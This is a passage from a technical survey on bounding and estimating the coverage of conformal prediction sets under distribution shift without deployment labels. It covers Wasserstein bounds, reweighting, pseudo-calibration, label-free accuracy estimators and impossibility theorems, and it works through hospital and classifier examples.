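The worst ratio follows from the triangle argument. Replacing each score by the share of validation scores at or below it keeps the scores in order, so coverage does not change, but it spreads the validation scores evenly between 0 and 1. This makes C equal to 1 and W1 equal to the average gap. If the average gap is T, the gap at alpha = 0.1 can be as large as √(2T). If T is 5 points, coverage of the 90% sets could fall by 32 points, to 58%.

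Correia and Louizos use the total gap mainly as an optimisation target when choosing weights for the validation scores, and aiming for a low average is sensible there. They also derive a bound for a fixed alpha that doesn't require deployment labels, but they describe it as loose.

### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

The W1 distance between score distributions depends on deployment labels, so the analyst still has to relate it to the inputs. Xu and colleagues do this for models that predict a number. Let h(x) be the prediction and |h(x) − y| the score. Let f_P(x) be the label of x in validation and f_Q(x) its label in deployment.

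Their derivation uses an imaginary third set of scores, which the deployment inputs would have if their labels still followed f_P. The distance from the validation scores to the imaginary scores comes from covariate shift, because only the inputs differ. The distance from the imaginary scores to the real deployment scores comes from concept shift, because only the labels differ. By the triangle inequality, W1 between the real score distributions is at most the sum, and

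$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{2C\left(\kappa\,W_1(P_X,Q_X)+\eta\,W_1(\tilde Q_Y,Q_Y)\right)}.$$

P_X and Q_X are the input distributions, Q_Y is the distribution of deployment labels, and Q̃_Y is the distribution these labels would have under f_P. The factor κ is the Lipschitz constant of |h(x) − f_P(x)|, and η is the largest ratio of a difference in scores to a difference in labels.

Unlabelled inputs can be used to estimate only one of the four unknown quantities inside the inner brackets, W1(P_X, Q_X). Xu and colleagues treat κ as something a developer can reduce by training h, but κ also depends on f_P. If the true label jumps between neighbouring inputs and the prediction does not, κ is infinite. The bound on the error rate depended on the labels in the same way, through L_η. The derivation also treats the label as an exact function of the input, although the paper's setup includes random noise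 in the labels.

The concept-shift term has a more serious weakness, because η is infinite whenever two inputs have the same label and different scores, which is usual for an imperfect model. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the label equals x in validation and 1 − x in deployment, and the model predicts x. The model is always right in validation and almost always wrong in deployment, but W1(Q̃_Y, Q_Y) is zero because the labels have the same distribution in both. The bound still holds because η is infinite. An input of 0.2 in validation and an input of 0.8 in deployment both have the label 0.2, but their scores are 0 and 0.6, so the ratio divides by zero. The split shows how the two kinds of shift contribute, but the second term rarely gives a usable number.

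In their 2026 paper on normalizing flows, Xu and colleagues extend the square-root bound to the gap at each individual input, averaged over the deployment inputs. To remove the square root inside the average, they replace √W with W + 1/4. The resulting bound stays above zero even when there is no shift. In that case, with a density limit of 3 and the usual score |h(x) − y|, it still allows a gap of 61 points. The added 1/4 is unnecessary, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average.

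### Training a model to reduce the gap

Xu and colleagues also use W1 during training, in a method called Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction (WR-CP). It is meant for deployment data that are an unknown mixture of several labelled training sources, such as road segments or regions.

1. Estimate the density of the inputs in the validation data and in each source. The ratio of the two densities gives each validation case a weight, which corrects for covariate shift.
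2. Train the model to minimise its prediction error plus β times a penalty. The penalty is the sum, over the sources, of W1 between the source's scores and the reweighted validation scores. It represents the concept shift that the weights cannot remove.
3. In deployment, estimate the density of the unlabelled inputs, reweight the validation scores to match, and take their (1 − alpha) quantile as the threshold.

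In tests on six datasets of aircraft noise, traffic speed and the spread of influenza-like illness, the method's coverage gap averaged 3.2 points over values of alpha from 0.1 to 0.9. Its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method that protects against the worst mixture. They were larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the penalty makes the model's predictions less accurate.

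The experiments also show that covariate shift and concept shift can partly offset each other. On traffic data from Seattle, reweighting for covariate shift alone increased the distance between validation and deployment scores and made coverage worse, because the change in inputs had partly offset the change in labels. A bound that adds the two distances cannot account for this offset. In another comparison, at alpha = 0.2, WR-CP had an average gap of 3.1 points, while a version without reweighting had a gap of 2.3 points but larger sets.

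W1 between labelled scores was a good indicator of the average gap. Their rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 on the six datasets, compared with 0.37 to 0.88 for total variation. This supports using W1 as a training objective, but it is weaker evidence for a safety bound, because the distances came from labelled test scores and the gaps were averages over alpha.

The method has a guarantee for a fixed alpha, which comes from the gaps measured on each source rather than from W1. At any threshold, the gap for a mixture is at most the largest gap for any of its sources, and the developer can measure those gaps with labels. At the same guaranteed coverage, WR-CP's prediction sets were 27% smaller on average than the worst-case method's, but they were no smaller on the Seattle data and were larger on the aircraft data. The guarantee fails if the deployment data contain something no source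 contains, such as images from a new type of camera.

### Raising the threshold in advance

A developer who knows a limit on the shift can keep the target coverage by raising the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. Long and colleagues distinguish two corrections. One raises the quantile level, so that the threshold is a higher-ranked validation score. The other adds a fixed amount to the threshold.

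If the W-infinity distance between the two score distributions is at most r, adding r to the threshold is enough to maintain coverage, because for single numbers W-infinity is the largest difference between two distributions at the same quantile. This requires no limit on the density.

The Lévy-Prokhorov model of Aolaritei and colleagues, in which at most a share ρ of the scores moves further than ε, needs both corrections. Of the scores at or below τ in validation, all but a share ρ end at or below τ + ε, so

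$$F_Q(\tau+\varepsilon)\ge F_P(\tau)-\rho.$$

This is why taking τ at the level 1 − alpha + ρ and adding ε preserves the target coverage.

Because τ comes from a sample, its true level may be lower than intended. Long and colleagues give a correction that makes the level high enough for at least a share 1 − β of possible validation samples. With n scores, the developer raises the level by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), which is 2.7 points for 2,000 scores and β = 5%. If ρ is 5%, ε is 0.04 and alpha is 0.1, the level is 90 + 5 + 2.7 = 97.7%, and the threshold is the 1,956th-lowest of the 2,000 scores plus 0.04. Without the adjustments for shift and sampling, the threshold would be the 1,801st-lowest score.

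This formula requires at least 639 validation scores to give a finite threshold for a level of 95% before the sampling correction. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which Long and colleagues also describe, requires only 59.

The sample can correct for its own sampling error, but r, ρ and ε have to come from elsewhere. Long and colleagues take the limit on the shift as given. Even without shift, the W-infinity radius that they derive for sampling error is

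$$r=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where m is a lower limit on the density of the scores over their whole range. With 2,000 scores, β = 5% and m = 0.1, r is 0.30, a large addition when scores run from 0 to 1. They note that users rarely know m and usually tune the radius, which loses the guarantee.

### Why a measured distance cannot establish an assumed shift

Siahkali and colleagues assume a limit on the shift within each class: the W-infinity distance between the validation and deployment photographs of each diagnosis is below ρ. (This ρ is a distance between inputs, not the share ρ in the Lévy-Prokhorov model.) They also assume that the share of each diagnosis stays the same. If the score of a fixed label changes by at most κ per unit of distance, no true-label score moves by more than κ × ρ, and the coverage gap is at most C × κ × ρ.

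They treat ρ as known in advance, for example from the physical limits of a sensor. A hospital with only unlabelled photographs might want to use its measured W1 instead, but the inequality runs the wrong way. Moving the photographs of each diagnosis separately is one valid plan for turning the validation inputs into the deployment inputs. Let ρ_mix be the average distance in the best plan of this kind. W1 is the smallest average over all plans, including those that match photographs with different diagnoses, so

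$$W_1(P_X,Q_X)\le\rho_{\text{mix}}\le\rho.$$

The guarantee needs an upper limit on ρ, and W1 is a lower limit.

The difference can be as large as the feature space allows. Suppose half the validation photographs are benign and lie at point A, and half are malignant and lie at point B, a distance of 0.5 away. In deployment, the two groups swap places. Each class has moved by 0.5, but the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so W1 is zero and no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal the swap. A classifier that labelled every validation photograph correctly would misclassify every deployment photograph.

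An analyst can use a measured distance to reject an assumed ρ. This requires a lower confidence limit on W1, which can be computed from the means of a single function with Lipschitz constant 1. The analyst chooses the function, such as a brightness feature, using half of each sample, then compares its means on the other halves. With 1,000 photographs in each remaining half and features of diameter 1, the 95% margin is 0.055. If the means differ by 0.12, the lower limit on W1 is 0.065, which rules out ρ = 0.05. The hospital's measured distance of 0.05 is too small for this method to help much. The permutation test has ruled out ρ = 0, but no larger value.

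The refutation also assumes equal shares of each diagnosis. If the share of photographs at B rises from 50% to 60% and nothing else changes, W1 is 0.05, although no class has moved. A measured distance above ρ therefore shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false, and the analyst needs labels or other evidence to tell which.

The W-infinity assumption is also easy to violate. Siahkali and colleagues add Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits. This noise has no upper limit, so no finite ρ applies. With thresholds set on the original images for 80% coverage, actual coverage was 72% at a low noise level and 24% at the highest level in their results table. An average distance such as ρ_mix stays finite under this noise, but its bound includes the square root.

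### The hospital's bound

In the running example, suppose that each photograph's diagnosis and the share of each diagnosis stay the same. Suppose also that ρ_mix equals the input W1, so the upper confidence limit of 0.089 applies to both. We cannot establish these assumptions from the unlabelled data. The scores lie between 0 and 1 with a density of at most C = 1.5, and the score of any fixed diagnosis changes by at most 4 per unit of feature distance.

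The W1 distance between the score distributions is then at most 4 × 0.089 = 0.356. The coverage gap is at most

$$\sqrt{2\times1.5\times0.356}=\sqrt{1.068}\approx1.03,$$

or 103 percentage points. The bound is vacuous.

The table shows how small the distance would have to be. It takes validation coverage as exactly 90%.

| Input distance | Where it comes from | Largest gap, in points | Bound on miscoverage |
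|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089 | 95% limit from 2,000 photographs per sample | 103 | Vacuous |
| 0.05 | Measured distance, without the margin | 77 | 87% |
| 0.048 | Expected limit from 8,000 per sample, without shift | 76 | 86% |
| 0.039 | Margin alone, for 2,000 per sample | 68 | 78% |
| 0.0002 | Needed for a gap of 5 points | 5 | 15% |

Because of the square root, a small gap requires a very large number of photographs. Halving the gap requires a quarter of the distance, and because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it requires 16 times as many photographs. For a gap of 5 points, W1 has to be at most 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002. Each sample needs about 69 million photographs to make the margin that small, and even then the measured distance would have to be exactly zero.

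Even without any shift, two samples of 69 million photographs would be about 0.0027 apart at the rate estimated for the hospital's features. The bound on the gap would then be about 19 points. Reducing the expected distance to 0.0002 would take about a trillion photographs per sample.

The analyst can tighten the bound slightly by not using C. As with the error rate, a ramp can replace the jump, here rising from 0 at a score of τ − r to 1 at τ. Miscoverage in deployment is at most the average of this ramp over the validation scores plus 0.356/r. Suppose 75% of the validation scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the rest evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that their density is at most 1.5 and τ is 0.8. The best choice of r then gives a bound of about 90%, before any allowance for sampling error in the validation scores. This bound is no longer vacuous, but it is still too loose to be of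 much use to a hospital.

A higher threshold does not help either. If the scores move by at most 0.356 on average, the share that moves further than ε is at most 0.356/ε. To keep this bound below alpha = 0.1, ε has to exceed 3.56. The scores only run from 0 to 1, so every prediction set would contain all ten diagnoses.

Siahkali and colleagues give another bound, which uses ρ_mix without a square root. It applies when the developer sets the threshold on deployment inputs, using the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Miscoverage is at most alpha, plus the ramp loss of width 1 on validation data, plus ρ_mix times the Lipschitz constant of the margin. With the hospital's figures from the bound on the error rate, the bound is 10 + 11 + 63 = 84%. Barring ties, each prediction set contains at most one diagnosis, so the sets cannot cover more cases than the classifier gets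 right.

A limit on W-infinity would be far more useful than one on W1. If no photograph moves further than 0.0083 within its class, the gap is at most 1.5 × 4 × 0.0083, or 5 points. That distance is 40 times the W1 that the square-root bound allows. Evidence for such a limit would have to come from the cameras and lamps, for instance from photographing the same lesions with the old and new equipment and from a physical limit on how much the equipment can vary.

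## Bounding miscoverage from the model's scores on unlabelled inputs

A bound based on input distance does not use the classifier's scores on the deployment inputs. The classifier scores every label, so the analyst knows which labels each prediction set contains but not which label is true. These scores give limits on coverage that hold under any shift, but the limits are very wide. Narrower limits require further assumptions, and several published methods give estimates without any guarantee.

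### Limits that hold under any shift

Coverage in deployment is at least the share of inputs whose prediction set contains every label, since such a set must include the true one. It is at most the share whose set is non-empty. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot narrow this range, because when a set contains some labels but not all, the true label could be inside or outside it.

The classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits from the first example now has 1,000 validation photographs. The target is still 80% coverage, the score is one minus the model's probability, and the threshold is again 0.62, so a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.38. If 1,000 unlabelled deployment photographs give 10 empty sets, 890 sets with one label and 100 sets with two, coverage on these photographs lies between 0% and 99%. The 10 empty sets must miss the true label, and every other set could miss it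 because none contains all three labels.

The lower limit would be zero for any photographs, because a set containing all three labels would need three probabilities of at least 0.38, which add up to more than 1. With this score and K labels, sets can contain every label only if the threshold is at least 1 − 1/K, and they can be empty only if it is lower. Therefore, either the lower limit is 0% or the upper limit is 100%. For example, a two-label classifier with a threshold of 0.7 has no empty sets, so if 30% of its sets contain both labels, coverage is between 30% and 100%. To guarantee 90% coverage in this way, at least 90% of the sets would have to contain every label.

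The upper limit can prove that coverage has failed. In the experiment where Siahkali and colleagues saw coverage of noisy digits fall to 24%, against a target of 80%, the sets contained 0.41 labels on average. At most 41% of the sets could therefore have contained any label, so unlabelled inputs were enough to show that coverage was at most 41%. The same check would have missed a failure on small photographs with ten possible labels, where coverage was only 30% but the sets contained 0.83 labels on average, which put the limit no lower than 83%.

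These shares come from a sample. With 2,000 independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.7 percentage points to the upper limit at 95% confidence.

### Bracketing the true-label scores

Correia and Louizos apply the same idea at every threshold. For each deployment input, they take the smallest and the largest score that any label receives. Let F_min(t) be the share of inputs whose smallest score is at most t, and F_max(t) the share whose largest score is at most t. The true label's score lies between the smallest and the largest, so F_max(t) ≤ F_Q(t) ≤ F_min(t). They use this to bound the gap without labels:

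$$|F_P-F_Q|\le\tfrac12\left(|F_P-F_{\max}|+|F_P-F_{\min}|+F_{\min}-F_{\max}\right).$$

By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most the distance from F_P to F_max plus the distance from F_max to F_Q, and the same holds with F_min in place of F_max. The formula is the average of these two bounds. The unknown F_Q drops out because its distances to F_max and F_min add up to F_min − F_max. Averaging the formula over the validation scores bounds the total coverage gap, which is the gap averaged over all alpha.

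For a single threshold, the bracket gives a simpler bound on the loss of coverage, F_P − F_max, which is never weaker than the formula's bound. In the animal example, F_P is 80%, F_max is 0% and F_min is 99%. The formula allows a gap of 99 points, while the simpler bound allows coverage to fall by 80 points, to zero.

Correia and Louizos also propose a narrower pair of curves. The lower scores come from a label drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, and the higher scores from a label drawn uniformly at random. At the threshold in use, all four curves have a simple meaning:

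| Label scored for each input | Height of the curve at the threshold | Animal example |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the largest score | Share of sets that contain every label | 0% |
| A uniformly random one | Average set size divided by the number of labels | 36% |
| One drawn from the model's probabilities | Average probability that the model gives to the labels in its sets | 90% |
| The one with the smallest score | Share of sets that contain any label | 99% |

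If the second pair brackets the truth, coverage is between 36% and 90%. Correia and Louizos found that it usually does but say they cannot guarantee it. The lower limit fails if the true label is less likely to be in the set than a random label, as when benign and malignant photographs swap places in the earlier example. The upper limit fails if the classifier is right more often than its probabilities imply.

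### Reweighting the validation scores

Correia and Louizos mainly use the bound to choose a new threshold:

1. Compute the true-label scores of the validation inputs and the scores of all labels for the deployment inputs.
2. Build one of the two pairs of curves from the deployment scores.
3. Give every validation score the same weight.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the bound on the total coverage gap, and re-estimate the density of the weighted scores after each step.
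5. Take the (1 − alpha) quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold.

The experiments used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The classifier chooses among 1,000 labels and was not trained on corrupted images. Each run used 300 labelled clean images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. The table gives average results at the highest severity, for a target of 90%.

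| Method | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.8% | 3.3 |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 48.2% | 29.4 |
| Reweighting with smallest and largest scores | 74.7% | 151.4 |
| Reweighting with model-sampled and random labels | 84.0% | 265.5 |
| Entropy scaling | 86.1% | 282.0 |
| Threshold from labelled corrupted images | 89.7% | 338.6 |

Only the last method guarantees 90% coverage, and it needs deployment labels. Both versions of reweighting recovered most of the lost coverage but still missed the target, and their coverage varied widely between corruptions. An extended table in the same paper gives slightly lower averages for the two versions, 71.3% and 79.5%. In that table, both versions had about 96% coverage for changes in brightness, but 48% and 66% for impulse noise, which replaces random pixels. A user without labels would not know which case applied.

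Kasa and colleagues' entropy scaling enlarges the sets when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. It did best of the label-free methods in this table, but its coverage dropped to 31.2% when Correia and Louizos also changed the label proportions. Reweighting stayed at 75.3% and 84.5%. Correia and Louizos warn that reweighting can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and advise testing for a shift first.

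Correia and Louizos also compare their bound on the total coverage gap with the true gap. For brightness at the highest severity, the bound from the smallest and largest scores was 9.8 points and the true gap was 9.5. Such a low bound is hard to explain. With 1,000 labels, every input's largest score is at least 0.999, so F_max is zero below that point. The exact bound is then at least half the square of the share of weighted validation scores below 0.999. A bound of 9.8 points would require at least 56% of the weight to lie on scores of 0.999 or more. They computed the bound on a grid, with an estimated density and no allowance for sampling error, and such an approximation can fall below the exact bound.

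### Pseudo-calibration

Pseudo-calibration is the method behind Siahkali and colleagues' bound without a square root. It takes the threshold from the predicted labels' scores on deployment inputs. The score is the negative margin, so the predicted label always has the lowest score. In terms of coverage, the bound (their Theorem 1) is

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-L_r(f,P)-L_\gamma\,\rho_{\text{mix}}.$$

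- **1 − α** is the guaranteed coverage of the predicted labels. The inputs that set the threshold and the new input all come from Q, so the usual ranking argument applies to their predicted labels.
- **L_r(f, P)** is the ramp loss of width 1 on validation data. If the set contains the predicted label but not the true one, the prediction is wrong. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error rate, so the ramp loss in deployment limits how often this happens.
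- **L_γ ρ_mix**, the Lipschitz constant of the margin times the average movement within classes, limits how much the ramp loss can rise between validation and deployment.

If the label proportions change, the bound needs an extra term, the total variation distance between the old and new proportions. The analyst still has to assume a value for ρ_mix, because the measured input distance gives only a lower limit on ρ_mix.

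The theorem's coverage guarantee is the target minus an upper limit on the error rate, so it is always weaker than the lower limit on accuracy that the theorem starts from. The prediction sets are also less informative than ordinary ones. Each contains at most one label, and the average size is about 1 − alpha under any shift, so failures no longer show up as a drop in set size. On the ten-label photographs at the highest noise level, pseudo-calibrated sets contained 0.79 labels on average, close to the expected 0.8, but included the true label only 29% of the time.

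Siahkali and colleagues developed a source-tuned version to get larger sets. It keeps the predicted label when the entropy of the classifier's probabilities is at most u, and otherwise substitutes a random label. Random labels tend to have higher scores, so they raise the threshold. The developer chooses the largest u that gives the target coverage on labelled validation data, then applies the same rule to the deployment inputs.

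The table shows results for a target of 80%. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. The last column gives the set size when the threshold comes from labelled deployment data.

| Images and noise level | Validation threshold | Pseudo-calibration | Source-tuned | Labels per source-tuned set | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
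| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 3.84 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 15.23 | 5.76 |

Plain pseudo-calibration did worse than keeping the old threshold on both sets of photographs. The source-tuned version exceeded the target in three of these four cases, with larger prediction sets than necessary, but fell far short on the noisiest digits. It also exceeded the target on two newer test sets collected to resemble CIFAR-10, where the old threshold covered about 65% of inputs. On a selection of ImageNet-C corruptions, with a target of 90%, the source-tuned version covered 99% of inputs, but its average prediction set contained 508 of the 1,000 labels.

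Siahkali and colleagues explain the failure on digits with an exact identity. Coverage equals the coverage of the partly random labels, plus the share of inputs that are rescued, minus the share that are missed. An input is rescued if its set contains the predicted label but not the random label that replaced it. It is missed if its set contains the predicted label but not the true one. For the noisiest digits, this gives a coverage of 79.9 + 20.1 − 47.5 = 52.5%. An analyst without labels can estimate the first two terms but not the missed share.

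On average, the method can make up for misses on at most a share alpha of inputs, because the partly random labels have an average coverage of at least 1 − alpha. With a coverage target of 80%, source tuning can make up for about 20 percentage points of missed inputs, but the noisiest digits had 47 points.

The guaranteed coverage is much lower than the coverage measured in most of the tests. For CIFAR-100 at noise 0.3, source tuning raised the guaranteed coverage from 17% to 36%, while actual coverage was 93%. Calculating even the 36% required deployment labels to measure the ramp loss. The hospital's bound on miscoverage under plain pseudo-calibration was 84%, and source tuning can lower it by at most alpha, to 74%.

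### Likelihood-ratio weighting

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the weighting that restores the target coverage under pure covariate shift. Let w(x) be the ratio of Q to P at x. The threshold for a new input x is the smallest t for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\left(\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)+w(x)\right).$$

The calculation includes the new input's weight and treats the input's score as infinite, which plays the same role as the "+ 1" in ordinary split conformal prediction.

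Suppose half the validation photographs come from phones and half from a special camera, while 80% of deployment photographs come from phones. Each phone photograph then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each special-camera photograph has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that, of the ten validation scores in the first example, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.90 belong to phone photographs. The ten weights add up to 10. With alpha at 0.2, the threshold for a new phone photograph is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 0.8 × (10 + 1.6) = 9.28. The scores up to 0.62 have a total weight of only 8.4, so the threshold rises to 0.90. For a new special-camera photograph, the cumulative weight must reach only 0.8 × (10 + 0.4) = 8.32, so the threshold stays at 0.62.

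Unequal weights reduce the information in the sample. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the result as a loss of reliability, because coverage varies more from one validation sample to another. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example this is 100/13.6, so the ten scores carry about as much information as seven equally weighted ones.

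The guarantee requires the true ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024), which studies coverage for a single fixed validation sample, also assumes the ratio is known. *KMM-CP* (2026) points out that weights learned from unlabelled inputs lose the finite-sample guarantee, and that coverage then depends on how accurate the weights are.

We can put a limit on this loss. Suppose the estimated ratio ŵ has an average of 1 over P. The weights are then exactly right for some other input distribution, Q̂. Coverage on Q can be lower than coverage on Q̂ by at most their total variation:

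$$TV(\hat Q,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P\left|\hat w(x)-w(x)\right|.$$

The ratio w is unknown, and no estimator can reliably recover total variation from samples without further assumptions. Ge, Mukherjee and Fan (2024), in *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift*, face the same difficulty with models that predict a number. They prove finite-sample results for intervals built from an estimated ratio, but these results include a term for the estimate's average error. Their method for shifts other than covariate shift assumes that some map from deployment inputs to validation inputs restores the original label probabilities, an assumption the analyst cannot confirm without labels.

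On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, estimated ratios raised coverage only from 29.8% to 48.2%. On an artificial problem with four input features, they left coverage only slightly too low. The method is therefore most credible when a shift involves a few recorded categories. For example, if only the mix of cameras has changed, the analyst can estimate the ratio by counting the photographs from each type of camera, and can calculate confidence limits for it. The analyst would still have to argue that the distribution of photographs within each type, and their label probabilities, have not changed.

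Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting for label shift, with the ratio of label shares instead of the ratio of inputs. Without deployment labels, those shares also have to be estimated.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate the classifier's accuracy instead of bounding its coverage. The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean probability that the classifier gives to its predicted labels. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that average confidence usually exceeds accuracy under shift. The paper therefore also predicts the fall in accuracy from the difference of confidences, which is the fall in average confidence from validation to deployment.

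Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), counts the inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold instead of averaging probabilities. The developer sets the threshold so that the share of validation inputs below it equals the validation error rate. The share of deployment inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in deployment.

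Suppose the animal classifier is 78% accurate in validation, and its average confidence falls from 90% in validation to 86% in deployment. The share of photographs with confidence below 0.7 rises from 22% to 30%. Average confidence then gives an estimated deployment accuracy of 86%, the difference of confidences gives 78 − 4 = 74%, and ATC gives 70%. All three estimates use the same outputs, and without labels the developer cannot tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

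The 2022 paper shows that no label-free method can work in general without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. If two hospitals have identical photographs but different labels, every label-free method gives them the same estimate. ATC assumes that the relation between confidence and errors stays stable. A classifier that becomes confidently wrong on a new type of image breaks this assumption, and its estimated error rate may fall.

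*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate with optimal transport, using the Wasserstein distance between the detector's output probabilities in deployment and the distribution of labels in the training data. Suppose half the training echoes came from targets and half from clutter (background reflections). In deployment, the detector assigns a 95% probability to clutter for 80% of echoes and a 95% probability to target for the rest. Its average confidence of 95% suggests an error rate of 5%.

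The cost of assigning an output to a class is one minus the probability that the output gives to that class. To match equal shares, the transport plan has to assign 30% of the echoes to "target" although the detector gives them a 95% probability of being clutter. The estimated error rate is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. If half the echoes still come from targets, at least 30% of the detector's decisions are wrong, so 32% is a much better estimate than 5%. But if targets have become rarer and the detector is right, 32% is far too high. Zang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat other label-free estimators on a public radar dataset. They also derive a lower bound for their estimator, but the true error rate still depends on how much the label shares have changed.

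For a safety claim, an estimator's average accuracy matters less than how often it is too optimistic. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* criticises earlier estimators for heavily underestimating the error in a sizeable fraction of shifts. Its own bound depends on a critic, a second classifier trained to disagree with the model on deployment inputs. The critic's disagreement with the model must rise under the shift by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement does.

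Training the critic also introduces error. Disagreement is either yes or no, so standard training methods cannot optimise it directly, and developers use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines surrogates that are inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data they may not produce the critic with the largest increase in disagreement. A critic that falls short of this maximum lowers the bound and can violate the condition the bound requires.

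An analyst could adapt the method to miscoverage by training the critic to predict labels inside the prediction sets in validation and outside them in deployment. The result would again depend on which critics are allowed. If the critic could predict any label for each deployment input, it would predict one outside that input's set whenever that set omits a label. Guaranteed coverage could then be no higher than the share of sets that contain every label, which is zero in the animal example.

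## Shifts that an input distance misses or exaggerates

The label-free limits and estimates above are either very wide or depend on an assumption about how labels relate to inputs. No label-free method can avoid this, because two hospitals can supply identical unlabelled photographs even when the model's miscoverage differs between them by 80 percentage points.

### Identical inputs, opposite labels

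Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of lesions into benign and malignant. Each prediction set contains exactly one label, which is correct for 90% of validation photographs. Hospital A's patients resemble the validation patients in every respect, so coverage there is 90%. Hospital B's photographs have the same distribution, but each has the opposite label to the one it would have at A. A prediction set is then correct at B exactly when it would be wrong at A, so coverage at B is 10%.

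The input distance is zero at both hospitals, whether it is measured with W1, W-infinity, total variation or MMD, and for every feature map. The classifier's scores for each label also have the same distribution at both, so collecting more photographs doesn't help.

The example also shows how weak any assumption-free bound must be. Suppose a method uses labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment inputs to compute an upper limit on miscoverage that holds with 95% probability under every shift. At hospital B, the limit must be at least 90% in at least 95% of samples. The data have the same distribution at hospital A, so the limit must be at least 90% equally often there, although A's true miscoverage is 10%.

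Few shifts reverse every label, but smaller changes are just as invisible. If a random share φ of the labels flips, coverage becomes

$$0.9(1-\varphi)+0.1\varphi=0.9-0.8\varphi.$$

Flipping one label in sixteen lowers coverage to 85% and leaves the input distance at zero. In some applications, people cause such changes on purpose. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraudsters who keep changing their tactics to avoid detection. If a fraudster copies ordinary purchases well enough, the label probabilities for such purchases change but the inputs hardly do.

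### A large shift that changes no score

An input distance can also exaggerate a shift. The hospital's classifier multiplies 512 features by a weight matrix with ten rows, one per diagnosis, so the features can move in at least 502 dimensions without changing any output. Suppose a new lamp moves every feature vector by 0.4 in one of these directions, and the true diagnosis probabilities do not depend on that direction. Every prediction set stays the same, and so does coverage. But W1 is now 0.4, eight times the distance the hospital measured. A permutation test would detect the shift immediately, and the square-root bound would be vacuous.

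The analyst could avoid this false alarm by measuring distance between the ten outputs instead of the 512 features. But a coarser representation misses more shifts, even though it exaggerates fewer. The outputs may leave out something that affects the diagnosis, such as the patient's age, and the distance would then miss a shift in it, as it did when debt was dropped in the lender example.

Real shifts can also look large but do little harm on average. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 90% coverage on one kind of data and measured coverage on another.

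| Change in the inputs | Number of labels | Average coverage | Coverage for the worst label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% |
| Human actions from a new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% |
| Human actions by new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% |
| Small photographs with corruptions | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% |
| Human actions from another dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% |

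Average coverage was well above the target after a change from clip art to photographs, even though the two look very different. It was also above the target for a new camera angle, but it fell to about half for a new sensor. Despite the high average on photographs, the prediction sets there contained the true label only 19.2% of the time for the worst of the 65 objects.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

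The flipped labels are a concept shift, but a small distance does not guarantee successful learning under pure covariate shift either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for learners that receive labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another. Under covariate shift, these learners can fail on similar inputs if no classifier in the class has a low error on both distributions. They can also fail when such a classifier exists but the inputs differ too much. In both cases, the learner's error can exceed one half with a probability of more than one half, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

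The example of even and odd incomes from the discussion of total variation shows why. All validation applicants had even incomes and repaid. In deployment, every income is one euro higher. In one town everyone still repays, and in another nobody does. Both are pure covariate shifts, and a lender without deployment labels receives the same data from both towns. The error rates of any rule for predicting repayment add up to 100% across the two towns, so the rule is wrong about at least half the applicants in one of them.

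The second town is implausible because we assume that repayment doesn't depend on whether an income is odd. This is an assumption about labels, like a limit on L_η, the rate at which label probabilities can change with the input. The theorems show that a guarantee needs some assumption of this kind.

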